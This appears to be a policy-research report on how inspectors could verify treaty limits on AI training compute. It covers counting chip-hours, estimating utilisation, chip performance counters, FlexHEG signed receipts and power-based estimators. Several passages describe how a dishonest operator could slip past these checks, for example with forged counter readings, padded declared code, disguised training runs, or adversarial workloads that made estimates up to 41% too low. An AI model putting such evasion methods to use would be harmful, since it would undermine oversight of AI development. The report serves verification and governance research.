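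To work out how many chips to inspect, Shavit converts training runs into days of H100 use at full speed. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, comes to 3,640 H100-days, and a hypothetical run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations comes to 115,000. Real runs take much longer (Llama 3.1 405B used nearly three times the hours this conversion gives), but full speed is the cautious assumption because it gives the smallest number of chips a violator could have used. If a developer owned 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine 771 a year for a 90% chance of catching the larger run within 30 days of its end. The calculation covers only runs of at least twice the limit, so inspectors would need to set their threshold at half the actual limit.

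This method samples chips instead of adding up their hours, and it needs chips that can log snapshots securely, which many existing chips can't do. Scher and Thiergart described compute accounting in 2024 but left the details to a report then in preparation, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues published in 2025 as *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

Baker and colleagues say inspectors must first confirm that the declared jobs happened as described, and then that the same chips did nothing else on a large scale. Inspectors would check the declared jobs by rerunning random segments, a method that is still a research problem. Even without cheating, two runs of the same code give slightly different results, so inspectors have to accept approximate matches. Shavit notes that researchers have already fooled the original version of the test.

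### Three ways to compare work with hours

For the undeclared work, Baker and colleagues set out three options. The simplest assumes that the operator ran its declared jobs efficiently:

hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The inspector assumes a high utilisation, which gives the fewest chip-hours that each declared job could plausibly have needed. Any logged chip-hours beyond the total for the declared jobs are unexplained.

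Another option is to estimate from sensors how many operations the chips executed, and to limit how many executed operations the operator may claim for each declared one. This requires knowing the energy per operation, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* finds that power readings alone constrain computing only weakly. This option is also hard to combine with the efficiency assumption when the declared job is training, because the cautious sensor estimate is calculated as if chips never repeat an operation, and the fastest way to train a large model often involves repeating some. The two can be combined for inference, which doesn't normally repeat operations.

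The last option is to match physical signatures, the patterns of power use or data traffic that each job produces over time. Inspectors count an hour as explained if its pattern fits the declared job. They need a reliable recording of the declared job's pattern, but they can do this without knowing the utilisation.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a GPU's supply current can reveal undeclared training, using one Nvidia H200 running a very small language model. The permitted work was inference and idling, and a sensor on the power cable recorded a total of 23.4 hours of current. A detector fitted only to permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within a few seconds,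 and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are strong results for a single chip, but one alarm every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day at a site with 10,000 chips and a sensor on each. A single alarm is too few to establish a rate, so the true number could be much lower or higher. The method also depends heavily on the reference recording. With one flawed reference, the same monitor missed all 188 episodes without raising an alarm on the permitted work. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. The experiment also prohibited all training, so it doesn't show whether signatures can distinguish an approved training run from another.

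*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors record a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs matched that traffic. This would provide evidence of what the site did without relying on chip time or an estimate of utilisation, though inspectors would still have to judge whether the declared jobs were legal.

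### False alarms and spare hours

Suppose an operator declares a run of 10²⁴ operations on H100s in 16-bit numbers, and the inspector assumes 50% utilisation. By the formula, the run should take about 561,000 chip-hours. If the operator was honest but reached only 35%, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B, its chips would have logged about 802,000 hours, leaving 241,000 of them, or 30%, unexplained.

The inspector could avoid this false alarm by assuming 35% instead. But then an operator who secretly reached a higher utilisation would finish the declared work early and have hours left over. *Deep Ignorance* measured a running speed of 56% of an H100's peak, so the table uses that figure for a dishonest operator. The table also assumes that the hidden work runs at the same speed.

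| Utilisation the inspector assumes | Chip-hours explained by 10²⁴ declared operations | Unexplained share for an honest operator at 35% | Operations a dishonest operator at 56% could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 802,000 | None | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| 40% | 701,000 | 13% | 4.0 × 10²³ |
| 50% | 561,000 | 30% | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| 56% | 501,000 | 38% | None |

No row of the table protects both sides. The published runs of 2024 would also have failed this test at an assumed utilisation of 50%. Llama 3.1 405B would have had 9.6 million unexplained hours, enough for a second run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. About 30% of DeepSeek-V3's hours would have been unexplained if the inspector used the 16-bit peak, and 65% with the 8-bit peak.

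The amount of training that could be hidden depends on both the size of the site and the percentage of its chip-hours left unexplained. In the example, the unexplained 241,000 hours are enough for 4.3 × 10²³ operations at 50% utilisation, which is less than half of MIRI's limit for a single run. But at a site with 10,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 5.6 million chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for about 94% of the hours the site can log in a year to rule it out. For a run of 10²⁴ operations, they would have to account for over 99%. If the hidden run used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, it would need half as many chip-hours, so the number left unexplained would also have to be half as large.

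An estimate that can be off by 30% can't do this alone. Scher and Thiergart suggest combining it with evidence that some chips could not have taken part in a large run, whatever their utilisation. These could be chips without power, which are the simplest case, or groups of chips with very slow links to the outside. The right group size depends on the limit. A group of 128 H100s at 50% utilisation would take five years to perform 10²⁵ 16-bit operations, but only six months to perform 10²⁴.

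With a limit of 10²⁵, an operator could put 8,000 of its 10,000 chips into such groups and run inference on them. The other 2,000 chips could log 17.5 million hours a year, and the operator would have to explain 68% of those hours. If the inspector assumed 50% utilisation, an honest operator running at 35% could explain 70% and would just pass. It would fail if the inspector also had to rule out a hidden 8-bit run, because it would then have to explain 84%.

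Baker and colleagues would reduce false alarms by basing the assumed utilisation on what operators can achieve in practice and by helping less efficient operators reach it. Such help would transfer technology, possibly to a rival, but they argue that financial compensation could offset this and that the possible efficiency gains are limited. If hours remained unexplained, inspectors could ask questions, then investigate particular chips or jobs more closely, and in extreme cases demand that the operator switch its chips off. The harm from a false alarm depends on which of these steps the treaty makes automatic.

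### Why utilisation is hard to fix

Baker and colleagues cite utilisation from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. They say about 50% is already common for training. Utilisation varies more for inference, partly because operators may leave capacity unused so that they can answer some users quickly. An inspector at a busy commercial site would therefore need different assumptions for different services, and would have to know which chips ran which service and when.

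Even the same job on the same chips doesn't run at a constant speed. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that the speed of Llama 3's training varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. This variation is small compared with the other uncertainties, but 1% of the year's hours at the 10,000-chip site is more than a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations would need.

Inspectors could estimate the best achievable utilisation from records of similar runs or from a theoretical model of the cluster. They could also time the declared code on the same type of chip, but that would show only how fast that code runs, and the efficiency assumption requires knowing how fast the best possible code would run. A developer that finds a faster method has a commercial reason to keep it secret, even without intending to cheat. Baker and colleagues hope that a large improvement would change the job's physical signature,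 so that the third option could detect what the first one misses.

Inspectors may also need to check the peak speed in the formula. A chipmaker from the same country as the operator might understate it, which would make declared jobs appear to need more hours than they do. Inspectors could compare the chip with others whose speed they know, or take a sample apart and examine its circuits.

Chips can also execute more operations than an operator declares because they repeat some of them. Scher and Thiergart describe an operator that declares 10²⁵ operations while its chips execute 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they recompute results to save memory. This is more repetition than redoing the whole prediction step once, which adds only a third. The difference of 5 × 10²⁴ is five times MIRI's limit for a single run, so an inspector who counted executed operations could mistake an honest operator for a serious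 violator. But if the treaty let every operator execute 1.5 operations for each one declared, an operator that repeated nothing could hide 5 × 10²⁴ operations of other work.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the treaty could require operators to stay below a maximum ratio. It could also ban repetition, but this would make training considerably less efficient. Inspectors who count hours don't need a separate allowance for repetition, because it appears as lower utilisation. For example, chips that execute operations at 60% of their peak speed, with repetition at Scher and Thiergart's ratio, have a utilisation of 40%.

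An operator could also declare code that contains needless work, so that the job seems to need more time than it does. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check that the code has the normal structure of a training program. The version that is easiest to check may run slowly, so the operator might have to submit a second version that runs at the original speed and show that the two give similar results.

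### Counting the hours

Counting chip time is much easier than estimating utilisation, and inspectors could start with existing equipment. MIRI says site visits and cameras could be in place almost immediately if the parties allowed access.

The count begins with an inventory. Each chip has a serial number, so inspectors can compare a random sample with the operator's register, but the register must be accurate to begin with. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that US export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many it has now. Only data centres with a special export authorisation must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

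A serial number doesn't prove that the hardware carrying it is real. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replicas of servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, to replace equipment that had already left. They recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work. Power meters should help too, because a replica that does no computing would probably draw little power.

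Baker and colleagues propose installing electricity meters on each server's power supply units. One meter per rack would be cheaper but less precise. To count hours, a meter only has to show when the chips were active, which is much easier than measuring how many operations they performed. Tamper-evident seals and cameras would protect the meters, as they protect equipment at nuclear sites. Inspectors would read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, and also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

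Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they have records and a financial reason to keep them accurate. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the computing capacity that these companies supply to customers, which could give inspectors a second source for the hours. Billing records are less useful when a developer owns its chips and has no customer to bill, or when the government that controls the company also wants to hide the training run.

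### Idle, failed and shared chips

A treaty would have to define what counts as an hour in use. If it counts every hour that a chip is installed and powered, metering is simple, but the operator must explain idle time as well as work. If it counts only active hours, someone has to choose the power level above which a chip counts as active, and inspectors have to be confident that no useful work happens below it.

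When one chip fails in a large training run, thousands of others may wait while the developer restarts the job. Meta reported only that effective training time was above 90%, so up to 3 million of the 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B could have been lost to stoppages. At 50% utilisation, chips could perform 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, more than DeepSeek used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. The operator would need to log each stoppage, and inspectors would need a way to check that the chips were idle during it.

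Failed jobs and preliminary experiments also use accelerator-hours, about a third of the total in the *LinMix* project. The EU guidelines let developers leave most of this work out of a model's compute total. In an account of accelerator-hours, developers would have to declare it even if it didn't count towards the limit, because undeclared work would look the same as a hidden run.

Chips that break permanently should leave the inventory, preferably after an inspector has seen them. Shavit proposes investigating any owner who reports many chips lost or destroyed. Shavit also proposes exempting some chips, for example those used for teaching or small research projects and, at first, those used for scientific work such as climate modelling. Every exempt chip adds hours that nobody accounts for, so the exemptions need a total limit as well as a limit for each owner.

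Shared chips are harder to account for. If two customers use one chip during the same hour, adding up their bills could give two chip-hours where the meter shows one. Even a correct count can miss training. In some of Kimpson's tests, training ran alongside declared inference on the same chip and used the capacity that inference left over, so an hourly count would have been the same with or without the training.

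### The hour as a treaty unit

Accelerator-hours are well suited to verification because inspectors can count them in several independent ways without seeing the model, the code or the data. Inspectors need that access only when they check the declared jobs, which they would have to do whichever unit the treaty used.

A chip-hour represents more computation as chips improve, and weighting hours by the chip's rating only partly corrects for this. The change is easier to manage if the limit is set in operations and inspectors use hours only as their measurement, because the accounting formula has a separate peak speed for each type of chip. The assumed utilisation would still need regular updates as software improves.

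Hiding hours is a very different way to understate training from doing more work in each hour. To hide hours at a declared site, an operator has to bypass meters, tamper with seals or keep chips off the register. Each of these can leave physical evidence, and a large run needs many chips for a long time. If inspectors have full access, the true number of hours is probably close to the declared one.

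Doing more work in each hour doesn't change the number of accelerator-hours counted. If the treaty's limit is in hours, doing so isn't a violation, and the most efficient developer can perform the most operations. A limit of 561,000 H100-hours permits 10²⁴ operations at 50% utilisation and 1.1 × 10²⁴ at 56%. At 100%, which no real training run reaches, it would permit 2 × 10²⁴ in 16-bit numbers and 4 × 10²⁴ in 8-bit numbers. The parties can calculate this worst case, four times the operations at 50% utilisation, before they sign. They can reduce the factor to two if they can verify that a site uses only 16-bit numbers.

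## Counters inside the chip and whether an inspector can trust them

Chip-hours don't measure utilisation, but a chip's performance counters can record much of it. Engineers already use these counters to find out why a program runs slowly. With a reliable record from every chip, an inspector would not have to assume how efficiently the operator had used them. That reliability is hard to ensure because the operator owns the chips, runs their software and passes on the readings.

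### What current chips record

NVIDIA's *Profiling*, part of the manual for the company's data-centre monitoring software, lists counters that an operator can read continuously. The most useful one gives the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active. These circuits multiply matrices and do most of the arithmetic in AI training. Other counters cover the chip's ordinary 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic units, its memory, and its links to other chips and the rest of the server. The software also reports power, temperature and clock speed. It takes a reading once a second by default and at most ten times a second.

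None of these readings is a number of operations. The tensor reading is a percentage, averaged over the interval, so an inspector has to convert it:

operations ≈ time × peak FLOP/s × tensor activity × (clock speed ÷ top clock speed)

An example in the manual suggests how much clock speed can matter. A test program on an A100 performed about 253 trillion FP16 operations per second while the tensor cores were active 93% of the time. Multiplying the chip's peak of 312 trillion by 93% gives 290 trillion, which is 15% too high. The chip was probably running below its top clock speed, though the manual doesn't give the clock reading.

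The number format matters more. On an H100, a tensor reading of 45% could mean about 450 trillion operations per second in FP16 or 890 trillion in FP8. Some monitoring tools now separate the two. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, from a Harvard research centre, lists separate tensor readings for 16-bit, FP8, INT8 and other formats. Netdata's *Nvidia Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)*, the guide to a commercial monitoring tool, splits tensor activity three ways, also in per cent. An inspector could convert each percentage into an estimate of operations at that precision, at least on chips that support these readings.

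Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* that another of Nvidia's interfaces calculates its percentages from counters that run continuously. It therefore doesn't miss short bursts of work, but users can't read the raw counter values.

Nvidia built this software to help operators. Some chips can't record every counter at once, so the software alternates between them and estimates the values it misses. Reading the counters requires administrator rights on the server, which the operator has and an inspector normally doesn't. An administrator can also pause the collection, which leaves the readings blank. An inspector can see that data is missing when readings are blank, but may not be able to spot false ones.

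### Recognising training from nine readings

Even readings that can't give a total may show what kind of work a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested this with nine standard counters, read once a second. The counters record how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the chip and its server. The researchers collected 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours, on nine models of Nvidia GPU. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers had disguised almost half of the training runs as something else.

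They used the data to build a classifier, a program that labels each 30-second stretch of readings as training or something else. It was right 98.2% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on GPU models missing from the data used to build it. Against unfamiliar disguises, its accuracy averaged about 95%, but detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest ones, which were designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier.

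These are good results, but they only cover whether training took place. If a treaty allows training up to a limit, inspectors also need to know how much took place, and none of the nine counters measures arithmetic directly. The classifier also wrongly flagged 3.1% of the stretches that contained no training. If that rate held, a site running only inference on 10,000 chips would have about 300 false alarms at any moment. Inspectors could raise the threshold for an alarm, but they would then miss more training. The largest machines in the study had eight GPUs, far fewer than a large training run uses.

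The nine readings don't measurably slow the chip, which is their great advantage over detailed profiling, which records what each small program on the chip does. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE, an earlier monitoring method that relies on Nvidia's profiler, has an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300%. A job therefore takes 13 to 54 times as long, so a 30-day training run would last between 13 months and more than four years. Nvidia notes that the overhead depends heavily on which measurements the user selects and how many, so profiling arithmetic alone might slow the chip less. Inspectors could perhaps profile a few minutes of a declared run and use the result to calibrate the nine readings for the rest.

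All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. The researchers could compare the GPU's power reading with a smart plug's for 49 workloads on one desktop computer, but they had no outside check on the other counters. Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for monitoring an operator who owns the hardware. The operator must be unable to change the values between the counter and the monitoring software. The chip must sign its readings, so that nobody can replace them or resend old ones. The machine must prove that it is running the approved monitoring software.

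### Three designs for a built-in meter

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari puts counting operations on the chip at the third step, "requires R&D", which means it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari compares three designs.

The cheapest design adapts the counters that chips already have. A RAND report that Ansari cites says the H100 tracks operations internally, and that its maker could add a maximum set by a licence. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware (built-in low-level software) can access them. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined cheat.

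A more ambitious design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks with every computation, and it shuts down an essential part of the chip if the allowance runs out before a new licence arrives. Each block needs just under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that so few transistors leave enough room for defences against physical attack. The political problem may be worse, because whoever issues the licences can stop another country's chips from working.

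The remaining design puts the accelerator and a separate monitoring processor in one sealed enclosure. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but breaking it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through the monitoring processor. Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation, where operators usually cooperate, and sealed enclosures for treaties.

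### How FlexHEG receipts work

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose the sealed design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* and call it FlexHEG. The extra processor, which they call a guarantee processor, issues a signed receipt with each intermediate result that leaves the accelerator, stating how much computation went into that result. Adding up the receipts, back to the random numbers that a model starts from, gives the total computation for the finished model.

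Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of the same report, describe the procedure:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. The guarantee processor gives the new session a number and starts its count of operations at zero.
3. When the accelerator sends a result to another one, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log. The log lists every session that contributed to the result and how many operations each had performed.
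4. The guarantee processor at the other end adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
5. When the model leaves the cluster, a signed certificate goes with it, and the total is the sum of the entries in the log.

Listing every session instead of keeping one running total avoids counting the same work twice. The first three rows of the table follow Petrie and Aarne's example, in which two accelerators exchange results. The last row adds a later run that starts from the saved model.

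| Event | One running total | Log by session |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | 2,000 | A 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 | 3,000 | A 2,000 + B 1,000 = 3,000 |
| B sends the new result back to A | 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A 2,000 + B 1,000 = 3,000 |
| C loads the saved model and performs 4,000 | 9,000 | A 2,000 + B 1,000 + C 4,000 = 7,000 |

The running total is wrong as soon as B replies, because A counts its own 2,000 operations twice. Accelerators in a real training run exchange results many thousands of times, so the error would soon be enormous.

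In the last row, the log combines runs that the operator declared separately. Suppose the limit is 6,000 operations. Runs of 3,000 and 4,000 would each be legal alone, but the second run inherits the first one's log, which brings the total to 7,000 and over the limit. The MIRI draft does not settle whether successive runs should be added together. If a treaty required it, inspectors could use the log to add them without relying on the operator's account of where the starting model came from.

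An operator might remove the log and load the saved model as if it were ordinary data. The guarantee processor would therefore record the amount of all data brought in from outside, along with a digital fingerprint of it. Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor's confirmation of what the data was or a long delay before the chips could use it. They estimate that with a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations in stages would take at least 30 months.

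The log covers all work that could have influenced the model, which is more than most legal definitions count. If one model generates text to train another, the text would carry the log of the first model's training. The European Commission leaves that training out of the total, and the parties could subtract it because the log lists each session separately. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the log may miss work whose results an accelerator never sends on, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic data. The Commission does count discarded samples toward the total.

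To protect privacy, the guarantee processors can reduce the log to a signed statement that the total is below the limit. An operator could also combine receipts for everything a site did, including idle time, to show that they add up to the site's full capacity. This form of compute accounting uses signed records instead of an assumed utilisation. A log of a million accelerators needs only about 30 megabytes of storage.

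Receipts solve the problem of adding up operation counts but still require a way to obtain each count. Petrie and Aarne assume that each guarantee processor has a count of the operations its own accelerator has performed, and suggest that this count could come from performance counters, the code or power use. They also describe a stronger version in which the developer declares every operation, including its number format, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the results. This version could give separate counts for each precision and might reveal which operations were repeats, but it is much further from existing products.

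### How close authentic readings are in 2026

Some of the parts needed for a trustworthy counter already exist. Secure boot can stop a chip from running firmware that its manufacturer hasn't signed. Nvidia also builds a secret key into each H100, which the chip uses to prove what firmware it is running. Nvidia developed these features to keep cloud customers' data private. According to RAND, as quoted by Ansari, they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Ansari, relying on the 2025 FlexHEG report, adds that the features don't yet cover jobs that use several GPUs. An inspector also can't tell from a firmware signature whether the counter circuit underneath is accurate.

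Nvidia also has a product for monitoring fleets of machines, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data it collects from machines that a customer enrols, which include each GPU's serial number, firmware version, clock speeds and memory use, the time it spent slowed by heat or power limits, and the server's public internet address. An inspector could compare the serial numbers with a state's register of chips. But the collecting software runs on the operator's machine, and the reasons Nvidia gives for collecting the data are mostly maintenance and planning. For treaty use, the product would have to meet Rahman and Tajdari's three conditions.

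Physical protection is less advanced. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under the US standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware, all from IBM or Private Machines. They think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. AI chips are also harder to seal than cryptographic devices because more heat has to leave the enclosure. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open research problem.

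Ansari argues that an enclosure that reveals tampering is good enough for a treaty, even if its protection isn't perfect. A state with a specialised laboratory can alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one is implausible, and inspectors who open a random sample might find the traces. Petrie and Aarne think existing seals and cameras would be fairly simple to adapt.

The argument is weaker if the declarant's own companies design or make the chips. A flaw hidden in the design would be in every chip, and inspectors would find no broken seal. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting a result only if two agree. Publishing the design of one small processor is much easier to imagine than publishing the whole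 accelerator's design, but it leaves any counter inside the accelerator unexamined.

### Counted operations as a unit for rival states

A counter inside the chip would measure operations, the quantity inspectors have most trouble estimating, and a sealed counter could do so without revealing the model. But no sealed counter exists yet. With today's chips, the readings come from equipment the declarant controls, so counted operations are about as verifiable as the developer's own estimates. They are useful mainly as a consistency check, because false readings would have to match the declared code, the chip-hours and the metered electricity use to escape detection.

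The operation count is more consistent across chip generations than chip-hours, but not perfectly consistent. The same training could give a lower count on newer accelerators, because the count includes repeated operations and newer accelerators may need fewer of these, since they usually have more memory. The readings also change between generations, and NVIDIA warns in its manual that users should not assume a counter on one chip is available on another. The treaty would need a conversion table for every chip model, with each number format listed separately.

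How far a dishonest declarant could understate the count depends almost entirely on tamper resistance. If the readings are genuine, the remaining errors are about as large as in the A100 example, and calibration could shrink them. If the declarant can forge the readings, they don't limit how far the count can be understated, and the inspector has to go back to chip-hours multiplied by peak speed. A secret flaw would leave the parties believing the readings were genuine when they could be forged, so it would be unwise to use a new meter without a separate count of hours.

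Older chips make this a problem for many years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would replace other chips in frontier training 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers began work on them. If that work began at the end of 2026, the replacement would be complete between 2030 and 2034. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which no longer looks achievable.

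If the limit were low, it wouldn't be enough for new chips with meters to replace older ones at the frontier. A thousand A100 chips, released in 2020, could still perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, in 74 days of 16-bit training at 50% utilisation. Inspectors would have to count the hours of such chips, or have them taken out of service, long after new ones came with meters.

Rival chipmakers are a further obstacle, because China would have to accept a meter in Nvidia's chips and the United States one in Huawei's. Ansari points out that such hardware schemes depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that China is investing heavily to end its own dependence on them. As China succeeds, a design that only Nvidia and its suppliers adopt will cover less of the world's computing.

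A meter outside the accelerator may be easier for both sides to accept. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster with a version that acts as the guarantee processor. A third party could make this card for several brands of accelerator and add it to servers already in use. The card could issue receipts for data passing between servers, but those receipts wouldn't cover traffic between chips in the same server. It would still need a count of operations from the accelerators, or an estimate from measurements such as power.

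## Laboratory tests that infer operations from power

Power measurements could replace an operation counter because every operation uses some energy, whatever the chip's software reports. In 2026 a researcher supported by the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory tested this on two Nvidia V100 accelerators in one workstation, aiming to estimate the number of operations in a training run without seeing the developer's code or data. Three other studies from the same year examine whether a chip or a site is training at all, which may be an easier question.

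### Estimating operations on two V100s

The estimator used three signals. The first was the combined power draw of the two chips, which the researcher calculated by reading each chip's own sensor twice a second and adding the results. The second was the share of clock cycles in which the chip was moving data to or from its memory, measured by a memory counter. The third was the number of bytes the chips exchanged, measured by counters on the links between them.

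The calculation subtracts the energy that didn't go into arithmetic and divides the rest by the energy per operation:

operations = (energy above idle − memory energy − link energy − overhead) ÷ energy per operation

Energy above idle is the measured energy minus what the chips would have drawn idling for the same time. For memory energy, the researcher used the counter and the memory's top speed to estimate how many terabytes were moved, then multiplied that by a constant in joules per terabyte. Link energy has its own constant. The overhead covers board activity that doesn't depend on how much the chips compute, and is a fixed power multiplied by the length of the job.

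The researcher measured the idle power directly, but the other constants have to come from runs with a known number of operations. Two V100s are too small to train a current language model, so a script imitated the process by building a small one and training it on random tokens for a set number of steps. Each chip held a full copy of the model, and after every step the chips averaged their corrections over the links.

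The researcher ran the script in 91 configurations, which differed in the model's width and depth, the length of the passages and several other settings. The researcher dropped three that kept the chips busy less than 80% of the time, because a real developer would want to use the hardware fully, and ran ten trials of each of the other 88.

The researcher counted the true number of operations with FlopCounterMode, a tool in the programming library PyTorch. It intercepts each matrix multiplication as the program runs and calculates the operations from the sizes of the matrices. For example, multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2 × m × k × n operations. The count doesn't depend on how the chip carries out the multiplication, so it is close to the model operations that a treaty would probably limit.

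The researcher calibrated the estimator on a random two-thirds of the configurations, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this 200 times with different splits.

| Estimator | Constants set by calibration | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Power, memory and link traffic | 4 | 15.1% |
| Power and memory traffic | 3 | 15.1% |
| Power alone | 2 | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals | Over 1,000 | 10.4% |

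The two extra signals made the estimate slightly worse. Memory traffic, link traffic and duration probably tend to rise together in larger runs, so the calibration may not have cleanly separated the energy due to each. This is convenient for inspectors, because a power meter is easier to install than a tap on the links between chips.

The neural network also used the job's length, its average power and several ratios between the signals. Its median error came close to the researcher's target of below 10%. The three-signal formula was wrong by more than 20% for many configurations.

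Measuring for longer would probably not help much, because the errors seem to come from differences between configurations rather than noise. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) used almost 3,000 training runs on six GPUs to test whether utilisation predicts power. With one straight-line formula for each GPU, the mean error was around 10%. With a separate formula for each number format and batch size (the number of passages a chip processes at once), it fell to around 1%, about as much as repeats of the same run varied.

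An inspector who knew those settings could therefore make much better estimates, but would have to get them from the developer or from the code, which the V100 test was meant to keep private. Errors also grow when an inspector works backwards from power to operations. If half of a chip's power draw did not vary with utilisation, a 10% error in power would become a 20% error in utilisation.

### The most accurate estimator was the least robust

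The researcher then played a developer who wants a low estimate. The rules gave this developer full control of the chips and general knowledge of the estimator, but not its exact code, and prohibited direct interference with the readings. An adversarial workload also couldn't use more than twice the chip-hours of an honest one with the same number of operations.

Under the strongest strategy, the median error rose to about 25%. In the worst configuration the estimate was 41% too low, so the true total was 1.7 times the estimate. This is only a modest improvement on counting chip-hours, which at an assumed 50% utilisation limits the error on 16-bit work to a factor of two. That limit is a firm maximum, whereas 1.7 is only the worst result one researcher found.

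The neural network had the lowest error on honest runs but was the easiest to mislead, probably because it had over 1,000 constants and only about 59 configurations to learn from in each split. It could learn how power, duration and data traffic are related in ordinary training, which helps it estimate other ordinary runs. A developer who wants to cheat has no reason to keep to those patterns, and outside them the physics of the chip does not constrain the network's output. The power-only formula has two constants, both with a physical meaning. It fits honest runs less closely, but for a job of a given length its estimate always rises with the energy used.

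Of these estimators, the one that was most accurate on honest runs was also the easiest to cheat. Inspectors choosing an estimator would therefore need to compare results from adversarial tests as well, and somebody would have to keep running those tests as training methods change.

The researcher also tested the program that decides when a job begins and ends. One adversarial workload caused it to record a single run as four. This error would matter more for a limit on each run than for compute accounting.

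### Old chips, random data and one researcher

The researcher used FP16 for every run, the shortest number format available on the V100, which Nvidia released in 2017. Newer chips can also train in FP8 or FP4, which usually takes less energy per operation, so an estimator calibrated on 16-bit runs would underestimate the operations in such training. Inspectors would need evidence of the format used, or would have to assume the shortest one the chip supports, which would often lead them to overestimate.

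Using random tokens weakens the test in two ways. Energy per operation varies with the data, so real text and a model that is learning might give different constants. It also means the test can't establish whether the adversarial runs would have produced a useful model. If they wouldn't have, the 41% overstates what a cheat could gain.

The power readings came from the chips' own sensors through Nvidia's software, so an operator who controls the server could replace them, just as they could replace readings from performance counters. The readings were also cleaner than an outside meter's would be, because they excluded the power used by the workstation's ordinary processor.

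Having one person on both sides could bias the result in either direction. The researcher knew the estimator better than a real opponent would, which makes the attack look stronger. But one person with limited time probably tried fewer ideas than a government laboratory would.

The same researcher had earlier tried the method on a single-board computer with a small built-in GPU. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports a mean error of 4.5% across 21 configurations, all in FP32 and none adversarial. The V100 figures are medians, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the error seems to have been greater on the two larger chips. The new hardware also required measuring every constant again. A treaty would need a calibration for each chip model, and perhaps for each server design.

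### Identifying training from a power cable

Each job in the V100 test was a training job that ran alone on its chips. An inspector at a commercial site would first have to distinguish training from other work.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. An inspector could own such a probe, so the operator's software couldn't change its readings. They recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million readings per second. The traces cover 25 tasks unrelated to AI, as well as inference and three kinds of training on 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

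Their classifier identifies whether a trace shows AI work and, if so, whether it is training or inference. It was right for 97% of traces from models it hadn't seen. Labeling every trace as training, the most common class, would have been right 55% of the time. The 97% is close to the 98.2% that Rahman and Tajdari got from the chip's own readings.

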